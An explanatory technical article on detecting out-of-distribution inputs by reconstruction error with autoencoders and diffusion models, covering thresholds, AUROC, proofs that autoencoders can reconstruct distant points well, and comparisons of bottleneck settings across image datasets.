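# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by reconstruction error, with autoencoders and diffusion models

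## How reconstruction error is used to flag unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that come from a different source than the model's training data. Researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, and inputs from the training source in-distribution, or familiar. An anomaly is an unfamiliar input, or an unfamiliar region inside an otherwise familiar one, such as a lesion in a brain scan or a scratch on a machine part. Detectors based on reconstruction use a model trained to rebuild familiar data. They measure the difference between each new input and the model's rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, and treat a large error as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

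A deployed model needs such a warning because it will produce an answer for almost any input of the right format, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) notes that on OOD inputs the answer is often wrong and confident. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting*, give a hospital example. CheXnet, a network that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions, receives every image the archive has tagged as a chest X-ray, and staff sometimes tag images wrongly. If a knee X-ray gets through, CheXnet can still report lung disease. If the hospital uses CheXnet's answers to order the radiologists' queue, that knee X-ray can move ahead of one from a patient with a collapsed lung. Wollek and colleagues found that CheXnet's outputs separated chest images from other images no better than chance. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT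 Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, added an OOD check to their chest classifier for this reason. Their check uses the classifier's scores and internal features, whereas a reconstruction detector needs no classifier.

### The autoencoder and the premise

An autoencoder is a neural network that encodes an input x into a code and decodes the code back into an approximation x̂ of the input. The number of values in the code is the latent dimension. For an input with n values, such as the pixels of an image, the usual reconstruction error is the mean squared error (MSE):

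$$E(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of this error over the training data. This requires no labels, since each input serves as its own target.

The code is usually much smaller than the input. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) trained several autoencoders on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. With a code of 16 values, the rebuilt digits were imperfect but legible, and with 64 they were much better. Digits can be compressed this much because they resemble one another, while most arrangements of 784 grey values look nothing like a digit. The code only has to record how one digit differs from another.

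The method assumes that a model that can pass on only limited information will learn to rebuild only familiar inputs. If an input has a different structure, the code should fail to capture it, and the decoder should return something resembling the training data, which makes the error large. Training does not guarantee this outcome. It lowers the error on familiar data but, as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) points out, does not constrain the error anywhere else. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that the error can be zero arbitrarily far from the training data.

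In easy cases, unfamiliar inputs do have higher reconstruction error. Michelucci tested an autoencoder with a 64-value code, trained on 60,000 digits, by adding a picture of a shoe to 10,000 test digits. The shoe had the highest error, 0.062. The next highest was 0.022, for a digit that a human reader could take for a 4 or an unfinished 9. This test used only one unfamiliar image, and a shoe is very unlike a digit. *Uncertainty Quantification for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) reports results for a closer pair, the digits 0 and 7. An autoencoder with a six-value code, trained on zeros, had an average error of 0.015 on zeros and 0.074 on sevens.

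### From an error to an alarm

A large error only means something next to the errors that familiar inputs produce. The standard detector therefore has these steps:

1. Collect familiar data and set part of it aside as a calibration set.
2. Train the autoencoder on the rest.
3. Compute the reconstruction error of every input in the calibration set, and take a high percentile of those errors, often the 95th, as the threshold.
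4. Rebuild each new input, compute its error, and raise an alarm if the error exceeds the threshold.

The calibration data have to be separate from the training data because a network may reconstruct the examples it trained on better than new ones from the same source. A threshold based on training errors would then be too low, and the detector would flag too many familiar inputs. With separate data, a threshold at the 95th percentile will wrongly flag about 5 per cent of familiar inputs, as long as the source stays the same. The percentile does not show how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch. The error itself is not a probability, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against reading it as a calibrated chance that the input is abnormal.

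Papers set the threshold in different ways, and some of these change what it means. *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026), which studies attacks on military networks, reports a 95th-percentile threshold that flagged 18,735 of 374,695 records, or exactly 5 per cent. A percentile taken over the same records that the detector is screening will always flag that share, regardless of how many attacks they contain, if any. The paper replaces it with a method that sorts the errors into a low group and a high group, so that the boundary can move when normal traffic changes. But this method always produces two groups, so it will put some records in the high group even when there are no attacks.

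The threshold can also be chosen by F1 score. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), which uses data from a research reactor, tries thresholds between the 90th and 99th percentiles of reconstruction errors on normal data and keeps the one with the best F1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies that the detector catches, so this method only works when labelled anomalies are available.

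### Origins

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described autoencoders in 1986, before they had that name, and for some years engineers called them auto-associative networks. Kramer (1991), in *Nonlinear principal component analysis using autoassociative neural networks*, used one with an internal "bottleneck" layer to compress data from simulated chemical reactions. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, built a detector by training a network on one class and treating poorly reconstructed inputs as members of another. Deep-learning versions followed in the 2010s. *OOD-RL-Bench* credits Sakurada and Yairi (2014) with early evidence that unfamiliar inputs are reconstructed poorly.

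One of the 1990s systems shows why it can be useful to train only on familiar data. *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, by Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues, describes an attempt to predict electric motor failures from the spectrum of the supply current. The group first trained ordinary classifiers on healthy and faulty recordings from one motor. These were right 92 to 100 per cent of the time on that motor, but 25 to 55 per cent on a second one. Customers could not supply fault recordings from motors that had not yet failed, so the group switched to an autoencoder trained on each motor's healthy recordings. Their field system declared a motor bad when more than five of its last ten readings had errors over five standard deviations above the training average. When the paper was written, the system had been exposed to one real fault, a clogged filter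 on a water pump. The pump's average daily error had jumped from less than one standard deviation above the training average to more than twenty.

### The bottleneck dilemma

Petsche and colleagues gave their network about 320 inputs and a hidden layer of 20 units. They chose 20 through experiments on the first motor, for which they had recordings of faults, and kept it for the other two without further tuning. Every later detector of this type also requires a choice of how tight to make the bottleneck, which is whatever limits how much of the input reaches the reconstruction. A small hidden layer is only one way to build it.

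If the bottleneck is too tight, the model reconstructs even familiar inputs badly. When Michelucci cut the code for digits to 8 values, the model reconstructed a 4 as a 9 and a 2 as something like a 3. The threshold rises with the errors on familiar inputs, so the errors on unfamiliar inputs can fall below it and go unflagged. A bottleneck that is too loose lets the network learn to copy any input, which makes the error small for everything. *SwinAD* (2026), a detector for industrial defects, has no small code and relies instead on dropout, which randomly deletes part of the signal during training. Without dropout, the decoder tends to copy normal and defective samples equally well.

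*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this need for tuning is a main reason why researchers have neglected reconstruction in favour of other methods. Tuning is difficult because a good bottleneck leaves a wide gap between the errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but with familiar data alone the user can measure only the errors on familiar inputs. Those errors generally keep falling as the bottleneck widens. Choosing the model with the lowest error on held-out familiar data, which is the normal way to choose a model in machine learning, therefore pushes the user towards a model that copies its input.

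### Diffusion models: a bottleneck made of noise

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove Gaussian noise of every strength from its training data. Its best-known use is to generate images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. For detection, the user starts from a real input x and mixes noise into it:

$$x_t = a_t x + s_t e, \qquad a_t^2 + s_t^2 = 1$$

Here e is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every pixel with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise level t usually runs from 0 to 1000. As t grows, a_t falls from 1 towards 0 and s_t rises from 0 towards 1, so the result contains less of the input and more noise. In the schedule that Graham and colleagues describe, a_t is about 0.89 for t = 100, 0.22 for t = 500 and 0.005 for t = 1000.

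During training the network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise. Call its prediction ê. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean input, because one can solve the formula for x and put ê in place of e:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - s_t\hat{e}}{a_t}, \qquad \hat{x} - x = \frac{s_t}{a_t}(e - \hat{e})$$

A diffusion model acts as a denoiser when it takes a noisy input x_t and estimates the clean one, x̂. Dieleman (2022) bases the title *Diffusion models are autoencoders* on this equivalence, though he calls the title "a bit facetious". The model reconstructs an input when noise is added to it and the denoiser removes that noise, and the result can then be compared with the original. The added noise takes the place of the encoder, and the denoiser takes the place of the decoder. The denoiser can go from x_t to x̂ in one step, which tends to give a blurred average of the clean images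 that would fit x_t, or through a chain of smaller steps, which gives one sharp image.

The network itself has no narrow layer, and Dieleman thinks one would probably do harm. Instead, the noise limits how much information about the input reaches the network, and it removes small features first. Noise differs from pixel to pixel, so it largely cancels when averaged over many pixels. Over a patch of 100 pixels, the average noise is a tenth as strong as in a single pixel. A face that fills the picture can therefore survive a noise level that wipes out a face in the distance. The denoiser has to fill in whatever the noise has wiped out, and it can only use the kind of detail its training data contained. That detail is roughly right for a familiar input but should be wrong for an unfamiliar one, which is the same premise as before.

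Choosing the noise level t involves the same trade-off as choosing an autoencoder's latent dimension. When t is very small, nearly all of the input's information survives, and the denoiser returns a near copy of any input. When t is close to 1000, almost none survives, and the denoiser generates an image that is no more related to a familiar input than to an unfamiliar one. Trying another latent dimension means training another autoencoder, but a single trained diffusion model works with every t, so the user can change it between runs. Graham and colleagues use this to reconstruct each input from many noise levels and combine the errors. A user who wants a single level still has to choose one, and trying every t does not by itself show which is best for inputs nobody has collected yet.

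### Measuring a detector: AUROC

Most comparisons of detectors report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance, given here in per cent, that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs have errors of 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar inputs have errors of 3 and 5. Of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, the unfamiliar input has the larger error in all except 3 against 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83. A perfect ranking gives 100 and guessing gives 50.

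The AUROC can also be close to 0. If the unfamiliar inputs in the example had errors of 0.5 and 0.8, the unfamiliar input would have the smaller error in all six comparisons, and the AUROC would be 0. The error would still separate the two groups perfectly, but in reverse, because the model rebuilds unfamiliar inputs better than familiar ones. Graham and colleagues measured an AUROC of 3.2 for a plain autoencoder trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Reversing the alarm would turn 3.2 into 96.8, but the user would have to know beforehand that the order was reversed. When Graham and colleagues trained the same type of autoencoder on the house numbers and tested it on CIFAR10, it scored 99.4, and a reversed alarm would have missed nearly everything. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge*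 (2026), which uses maps of how matter in the universe bends light, compromises by treating both unusually small and unusually large errors as suspicious in its autoencoder test. The allowance of false alarms then has to be split between small and large errors.

AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that the 95th percentile is a good threshold. Computing it also requires unfamiliar examples. Researchers who have such examples can report afterwards which bottleneck had the best AUROC, but that does not help a user who has to choose a bottleneck without them.

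### Settings that papers run together

Results also depend on what the training data contain. In the clean setting, every training example is familiar. In the contaminated setting, the user trains on a dataset that includes some anomalies, then looks at the examples in it with the largest errors. Michelucci notes that this works only if anomalies are too rare to affect training, as with credit-card fraud at around 0.1 per cent of transactions. If they are more common, the network learns to reconstruct them too. Papers differ on what "unsupervised" means. Bouman and Heskes reserve the term for the contaminated setting and call the clean one semi-supervised, while Graham and colleagues call a method unsupervised if it trains only on familiar data.

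Some detectors judge a whole input, as with the knee among the chest X-rays, where there is no abnormal region to point to. Others have to locate an abnormal region, so they keep the error of each pixel as a map. Averaging the error over a whole scan can hide a small anomaly. A lesion of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.6 per cent of a 256 by 256 scan, so even if the error inside it is ten times the error elsewhere, the average rises by only about 5 per cent. A design for one task may not suit the other. AnoDDPM, a diffusion detector for local anomalies, adds spatially correlated simplex noise instead of Gaussian noise. Graham and colleagues had to change it back to Gaussian noise because simplex noise made the detector worse at judging whole images.

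## Autoencoders that reconstruct points far from their training data

Bouman and Heskes examine the premise that a model trained only on familiar data reconstructs unfamiliar data badly. They begin with principal component analysis (PCA), an older way to compress data, because one can calculate its reconstruction errors exactly. They then extend the analysis to linear autoencoders, small non-linear networks and a network trained on handwritten digits.

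### A plane with zero error

PCA finds the directions in which the training data vary most. Suppose that each input x is a row of n numbers, and that the user has subtracted the average of the training data so that their centre is at zero. PCA keeps the d directions with the most variation, as the columns of a matrix V. These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. The code is xV, which has d values, and multiplying it by Vᵀ gives the reconstruction:

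$$\hat{x} = xVV^{T}$$

This is the point closest to x on the flat surface that the d directions span, called a plane here for any d. The reconstruction error is the squared distance from x to the plane, divided by n, so moving x parallel to the plane doesn't change the error.

Now take any point a on the plane. It is a combination of the d directions, so a = cVᵀ for some row c of d numbers. Its reconstruction is

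$$aVV^{T} = cV^{T}VV^{T} = cV^{T} = a$$

and its error is zero. Nothing in this calculation limits the size of c. If every training point lies within a distance R of the centre, then any c longer than R + δ puts a more than δ away from all of them, and δ can be as large as one likes.

Suppose two thermometers in the same tank measure degrees above or below the usual temperature. Their readings nearly agree, so the training points lie close to the diagonal, and all the readings are between −2 and 2. With a one-value code, PCA picks the direction (1, 1)/√2, and the reconstruction replaces both readings with their average.

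| Input | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.8), an ordinary reading | (1, 1) | 0.04 |
| (3, −3), thermometers disagree | (0, 0) | 9 |
| (100, 100), tank far too hot | (100, 100) | 0 |

The detector can flag disagreement between the thermometers. But when an overheated tank makes both read 100 degrees too high, the reconstruction error is lower than for an ordinary reading, so any threshold that flags the overheated tank also flags the ordinary reading.

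A linear autoencoder has the same fault. Its encoder and decoder each multiply by a matrix, with no non-linear step. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that when such a network reaches the lowest possible training error, its code spans the same directions as PCA. The encoder matrix is then VC, where C is some invertible d-by-d matrix, and the decoder matrix is C⁻¹Vᵀ. Their product is VVᵀ, so the reconstructions are identical to those of PCA. Extra linear layers do not help, because their matrices multiply into one. If the data are not centred, the network can use added constants to subtract the average before encoding and restore it after decoding. The plane then passes through the average of the data but still extends without limit.

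### Why ReLU networks inherit the fault

Practical autoencoders apply a non-linear function between layers. The most common is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. As long as no unit switches between positive and zero, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, so a ReLU network consists of a finite number of linear pieces. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a straight path outwards from the origin eventually enters one piece and never leaves it. The paper uses this to show that a classifier's confidence can approach 100 per cent far from its training data.

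A ReLU network's last linear piece could in principle begin far from the training data, but *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that these networks become almost linear as soon as they leave the training range. Xu and colleagues trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs outside that range. The lines explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in every case. This is a weakness for most tasks, because a straight line approximates a curve poorly, but an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, which is a linear target. The paper also proved that very wide two-layer ReLU networks can learn a linear target everywhere, including far from the data, if the training examples cover every direction. The theorem does not cover networks with a narrow code, but it suggests that ReLU networks are well suited to reconstructing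 points far from their training data, which a detector needs them not to do.

Bouman and Heskes give a simple case with training points exactly on the diagonal. Suppose these points run from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and the code is a single ReLU unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂). The decoder halves the code and uses the result for both coordinates. For the input (100, 100), the code is 200, so the reconstruction is (100, 100) and the error is zero. For the input (−100, −100), the code is 0, so the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 10,000. Along the diagonal, reconstruction error therefore fails to detect distant points only in the positive direction.

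On a linear outer piece, where the network computes x̂ = xA + b, the error stays bounded along a direction v only if vA = v, meaning the decoder exactly undoes the encoder in that direction. Any mismatch makes the error grow with the square of the distance. Bouman and Heskes saw such mismatches in trained networks and accept that a low-error zone may end somewhere. Their general proof covers only PCA and linear autoencoders. For ReLU networks, they have the diagonal example, experiments, and a theory that similar behaviour occurs more widely.

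The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), levels off at 0 for very negative inputs and at 1 for very positive ones. If all the hidden units are sigmoids, the final linear layer can only combine values between 0 and 1, so the reconstructions stay within a bounded region. If an input keeps moving away from that region, its reconstruction error must eventually grow. However, sigmoids make deep networks hard to train because the training signal almost vanishes where the function is nearly flat, so most designers use ReLUs instead.

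Bouman and Heskes expect activation functions with a kink, like the ReLU, to suffer most from this fault and smooth ones, like the sigmoid, to suffer less. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), however, reports that the output of a GELU network diverged on both sides of the training data instead of levelling off. The GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that also grows without limit for positive inputs. This suggests that sigmoid networks are safer far from the data because their output is bounded, and that smoothness alone would not protect them.

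### Toy networks and the gap between clusters

Bouman and Heskes trained autoencoders on three kinds of two-dimensional data: a single cluster, two clusters and a noisy parabola. Each cluster had 100 points. All the autoencoders had a one-value code, and most had five hidden units on either side of it. A deeper network for the parabola had layers of 100 and 20 units before the code and the same layers in reverse after it. They then mapped the reconstruction error across the area around the data and marked every place where it was below 0.1.

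The ReLU network trained on one cluster had a zone well outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the area the cluster occupied. In the opposite direction, the decoder no longer matched the encoder, though some errors were still low enough to hinder detection. Both parabola networks had even larger low-error areas outside their data, so the extra layers did not remove the problem. The sigmoid network trained on one cluster did much better, with a low-error zone that ended roughly where the data did.

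When the training data formed two clusters, the ReLU and sigmoid networks both had a zone of low error in the empty space between them. Bouman and Heskes suspect that the ReLU network's zone came from units that had barely changed from their random starting values. They attribute the sigmoid network's zone to an overlap between the sigmoids that reconstruct the two clusters. A substantial part of the sigmoid network's zone had lower error than many training points, though no point in it had lower error than all of them.

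Such a zone is hard to avoid because the network is continuous. Suppose the clusters are centred on (−3, −3) and (3, 3), and the network reconstructs any point close to a cluster as the centre of that cluster. Suppose also that inputs on the diagonal have reconstructions on the diagonal. As an input moves along the diagonal from the lower cluster to the upper one, its reconstruction is behind it at (−3, −3) just after it leaves the lower centre, and ahead of it at (3, 3) just before it reaches the upper centre. The network's output changes without jumps, so somewhere in between the reconstruction must equal the input, and the error there is zero. Pulling inputs more strongly towards the clusters can narrow this zone but cannot remove it.

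### Constructed images of digits

Pixel values have a fixed range, so images have no equivalent of the point (100, 100). Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. An image can still be unlike anything in the training data, and Bouman and Heskes looked for such images that an autoencoder would reconstruct well.

Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST. It had two convolutional layers on each side of a two-value code, with ReLU activations except for a final sigmoid that kept the output pixels between 0 and 1. Each code is therefore a point on a plane. For each point on a grid, they decoded the code into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder and measured its reconstruction error.

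The 4s and 5s occupied separate parts of the map, with the 7s between them. The error generally rose outside these areas, but it dropped around the code (−4.2, −5.2), beyond the training data. The image decoded from this point shares some features with the training digits but does not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the training image that the network reconstructed best. A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, had a very small low-error zone where the two classes meet. An image from this zone, a blend of a 0 and a 1, had an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed training image. The paper defines the error as a mean over pixels, but the mean squared difference between values from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1, so the figures are probably sums over all 784 pixels. This does not affect the comparison.

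A threshold based on the errors of familiar images would flag neither constructed image. The size of the gap in error is less informative than it looks, though, because a constructed image is by definition something the decoder can draw, whereas a real handwritten digit will hardly ever fit a two-value code exactly. A decoded image of an ordinary 4 might also have a much lower error than any training image. The two images count as failures because they are not digits, and someone has to look at them to know that. The second network had another low-error zone at the edge of the 1s, where there were few training images. Images from there were 1s drawn diagonally, which a user would probably accept as familiar.

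One fix is to check the code as well as the reconstruction error. In the thermometer example, the code for (100, 100) is about 141, while no training code is larger than 3. Several detectors that Bouman and Heskes review use distance or density among the codes. This can catch inputs whose codes lie far from the training codes, but it helps less where two classes meet, because an unfamiliar image there can have a code close to those of familiar images.

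### Is the network just copying?

A competing explanation is the "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to copy whatever it receives. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) reports results for three types of network trained to reconstruct features that a pretrained vision network had extracted from MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of 15 categories of industrial objects and surfaces. As training went on, the reconstruction error kept falling, but the AUROC, measured every ten epochs (passes through the training data), reached a peak and then dropped sharply.

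You et al. explain the drop with a single layer that multiplies its input by a square matrix w and adds a constant b. The training error is lowest when w is the identity matrix and b is zero, and the layer then copies defects as faithfully as everything else. They also trained a separate fully connected network for each category, and the AUROC then kept rising as the error fell. They conclude that when one network is trained on many categories, copying is easier to learn than what all the categories look like.

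Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, object that this explanation overlooks the code, the smaller set of values into which an autoencoder usually compresses its input. The square matrix has as many outputs as inputs. They prove that a network cannot copy every input if its code has fewer than half as many values as the layers on either side. In their proof, the layers into and out of the code are linear. A shorter argument for linear layers is that if the code has d values, their output can vary in at most d independent directions, so they cannot reproduce inputs that vary in more. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) also uses a narrow code to prevent copying, but treats a wide gap between the scores of normal and abnormal samples as a further goal. Cai and colleagues found that networks with codes small enough to rule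 out copying every input still reconstructed some abnormal regions.

The digit networks of Bouman and Heskes had two-value codes, far below this limit, and failed anyway. Their failure shows that copying every input cannot be the only cause of the problem. Bouman and Heskes go further and call it proof that the identical shortcut is not the cause, but it does not rule out copying in networks without a narrow code, such as those that You and colleagues studied. The thermometer detector also fails even though it cannot copy everything. Its one-value code prevents it from copying (3, −3), but it copies every point on the diagonal, so it misses the overheated tank.

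Researchers still use the copying explanation, often for large networks. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) calls copying a fundamental challenge for reconstruction methods. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) argues that language models that reconstruct their input are prone to copying because they have an enormous number of parameters. The paper instead has the model predict what comes next in a sequence, so that the target is no longer part of the input.

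### Constructed failures and real ones

Bouman and Heskes found their failing images by searching for them, not among inputs sent to a working detector, so their results don't show how often a user would encounter similar images. The search did not always succeed, and how easily they found a low-error zone depended on the random seed that set the network's starting values and on which digits they trained it on. Some zones disappeared after one epoch and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes don't report how many networks had such zones. A rare zone matters more when someone is trying to evade the detector, because an attacker with access to the network could run the same search.

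In *Rethinking Anomaly Detection*, the dissertation that includes this study, Bouman (2025) concludes that the premise is not guaranteed to hold in practice. The evidence supports this fairly limited claim, but a later experiment with real digits suggests that the detector still often works. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the autoencoder for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven. Its AUROC was 86.6, which rose to 89.3 when they widened the code from two values to nine.

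These averages can hide large differences between digits. Yamaç and colleagues report results by digit for a modified network with a second autoencoder trained inside the code space of the first. They set a threshold on its image error that flagged no more than about 5 per cent of any familiar digit. This threshold caught 97 per cent of the 2s and 95 per cent of the 0s, but only 12 per cent of the 1s and 10 per cent of the 9s. A second check, on how much the inner autoencoder changed the code, caught 58 per cent of the 1s but just 5 per cent of the 9s. Missing a 9 is less surprising than missing a meaningless shape, because a 9 can look a lot like a 4 or a 7, but these misses involved ordinary handwritten digits that nobody had to search for.

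Yamaç and colleagues attribute the missed 1s to how a network combines parts of its training data. Suppose the familiar inputs lie on two lines through the origin. Every point in the plane containing these lines is the sum of a point on one and a point on the other. A linear network that rebuilds both lines perfectly therefore also rebuilds the whole plane, including the empty areas between the lines. A non-linear network can in principle rebuild only the lines, but ordinary training does not penalize it for rebuilding the rest. In this account, a 1 lies close to the space that 4s, 5s and 7s span together. Making the code smaller can cause the opposite fault, in which the network keeps what the familiar groups share and loses what distinguishes them. Yamaç and colleagues, like *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, change the training to raise the error outside the familiar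 data.

### Searching the code space

Bouman and Heskes recommend that anyone who uses a non-linear autoencoder as a detector should at least search it for these zones. For a two-value code, the search repeats what they did with the digits:

1. Decode each point on a grid of codes into an input.
2. Pass that input through the autoencoder and measure its reconstruction error.
3. Look for codes with a low error in places where there are few or no codes from familiar data.
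4. Inspect the decoded inputs and decide whether they are familiar.

Searching codes is much easier than searching all possible images, and it still covers every input with zero error, because such an input equals its own reconstruction and is therefore an output of the decoder. The search can miss inputs with a small nonzero error, which lie near the decoder's outputs but not exactly among them. For example, it could miss a real 9 whose error is just below the threshold.

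A grid also becomes impractical as the code grows. With 100 steps per value, a two-value code requires 10,000 reconstructions and a 16-value code requires 10³². For larger codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest projected gradient descent but do not test it. This method starts from one code and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the error while keeping it within set limits. It can find a bad zone but cannot prove that none exists.

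A user can run this check with only familiar data, but needs someone who can tell a slanted 1 from a shape that is not a digit. Because the zones can appear and disappear between epochs, the user also has to search the exact version of the network that will be deployed.

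## Fifteen pairs of image datasets and no bottleneck that suits them all

Bouman and Heskes had to search for images that their autoencoders wrongly reconstructed well, but Graham and colleagues found whole datasets of them. They tested several kinds of autoencoder on fifteen pairs of image datasets as a comparison for their diffusion detector. When they varied the bottlenecks, no setting worked on every pair.

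### The pairs

In each pair, one dataset supplies the familiar images and the other the unfamiliar ones. Four datasets supply familiar images: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes and shoes), CIFAR10, SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces). Graham and colleagues shrank the CelebA pictures to 32 by 32 pixels to match the other colour images. They tested the Fashion-MNIST models on MNIST digits and each colour model on the other two colour datasets, which makes seven pairs. In the other eight pairs, the unfamiliar images are the model's own dataset, either turned upside down or mirrored.

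A flipped image has the same colours, contrast and amount of detail as the original, so a detector can recognise it only if it has learned how familiar images are arranged. Some of these pairs are odd tests, since a car is as ordinary facing left as facing right. Every autoencoder and the diffusion detector scored about 50 on mirrored CIFAR10 images.

The plain autoencoder, which had three convolutional layers in its encoder, scored 99.4 in one direction between CIFAR10 and house numbers and 3.2 in the other. Faces and house numbers gave a similar split. The model scored 99.9 at detecting faces when trained on house numbers, but only 2.7 at detecting house numbers when trained on faces. When trained on faces, it also scored 53.2 on upside-down faces, which is close to chance.

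### A bottleneck made of stored codes

The comparison also included an autoencoder with a memory bank, which Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, designed to stop the decoder from rebuilding unfamiliar inputs. The bank holds N vectors m₁, …, m_N, each as long as the code. The decoder never receives the code z itself, only a mixture of these stored vectors:

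1. Compute the cosine similarity dᵢ between z and each stored vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
2. Turn the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, using wᵢ = exp(dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ).
3. Set every weight at or below a threshold λ to zero, and rescale the others so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Decode the weighted sum ẑ = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ.

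The stored vectors are learned along with the rest of the network and stay fixed after training. The threshold is used because a mixture of many vectors might still approximate an unfamiliar code. When given a 9, a model trained only on 5s returned a 5 shaped similarly to the 9, so the error was large.

Gong and colleagues tested the design by treating one class of a dataset as familiar and the other nine as unfamiliar. Its average AUROC was 97.5 on MNIST and 60.9 on CIFAR10, compared with 96.2 and 57.1 for a similar autoencoder without memory. They stored 100 vectors for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR10, and reported that the number matters little as long as it is large enough, based on tests with one set of surveillance videos.

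### What changing the bottleneck did

Graham and colleagues made the code smaller by adding a fourth layer, and varied the memory between 50 and 2,000 vectors. The standard memory is 100 vectors for grey images and 500 for colour. The table gives the AUROC for five of the pairs, with the familiar dataset first in each pair.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | CIFAR10 / SVHN | CIFAR10 / CelebA | CelebA / CIFAR10 | SVHN / CIFAR10 |
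|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 3 layers | 75.0 | 3.2 | 75.3 | 42.1 | 99.4 |
| Plain, 4 layers | 95.1 | 2.7 | 66.4 | 65.2 | 98.8 |
| Memory 50, 3 layers | 28.6 | 7.2 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 98.7 |
| Standard memory, 3 layers | 56.9 | 4.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 | 98.6 |
| Memory 2,000, 3 layers | 88.4 | 26.8 | 61.2 | 67.2 | 95.2 |
| Memory 50, 4 layers | 87.6 | 7.0 | 62.3 | 71.7 | 97.2 |
| Standard memory, 4 layers | 77.3 | 7.1 | 66.1 | 75.1 | 97.1 |
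| Memory 2,000, 4 layers | 91.5 | 33.1 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 89.3 |

Adding a fourth layer raised the plain autoencoder's score on clothes against digits from 75.0 to 95.1 but did not improve its score on CIFAR10 against house numbers. With three layers, scores ranged from 28.6, which is worse than guessing, to 88.4, which is fairly good, depending on the size of the memory. Even if 50 and 100 vectors were too few, a user could not have learned that from in-distribution images alone.

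A smaller code tightens the bottleneck and a larger memory loosens it, yet both changes helped on clothes against digits, so there is no single correct degree of tightness. Four layers with 2,000 vectors gave the best autoencoder results on faces against CIFAR10 and on upside-down faces (80.3), but lowered the score on house numbers against CIFAR10 to 89.3. Graham and colleagues call this the worst result of any model on that pair, although one of their single-noise-level diffusion settings scored 74.8.

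The memory results may reflect the threshold λ as well as memory size. Gong and colleagues recommend a λ between 1/N and 3/N for a memory of N vectors, which is 0.02 to 0.06 for 50 vectors and 0.0005 to 0.0015 for 2,000. Graham and colleagues report a single threshold of 0.0025. If they used it for every memory size, it was below the recommended range for the small memories and above it for the large ones.

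### The error follows visual complexity

Graham and colleagues observed that autoencoders tend to do well when the familiar images have simpler textures than the unfamiliar ones. This effect was so strong in the three-layer plain autoencoder that, between any two of the colour datasets, the same one tended to have the lower errors whichever of the two the model had trained on. House numbers had lower errors than both CIFAR10 photographs and faces, and CIFAR10 photographs had lower errors than faces.

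An autoencoder can give busy images higher errors than smooth ones, whatever it was trained on. Suppose it keeps only the average of each block of four pixels. A block of fur with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 comes back as four pixels of 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.065. A block of smooth wall with values 0.50, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51 comes back as four pixels of 0.505, with an error of 0.000125. A real autoencoder learns what to keep, but much of what it learns, such as how neighbouring pixels relate, applies to most images. Busy photographs also contain smooth areas like sky, so a model trained on them learns to rebuild smooth areas too.

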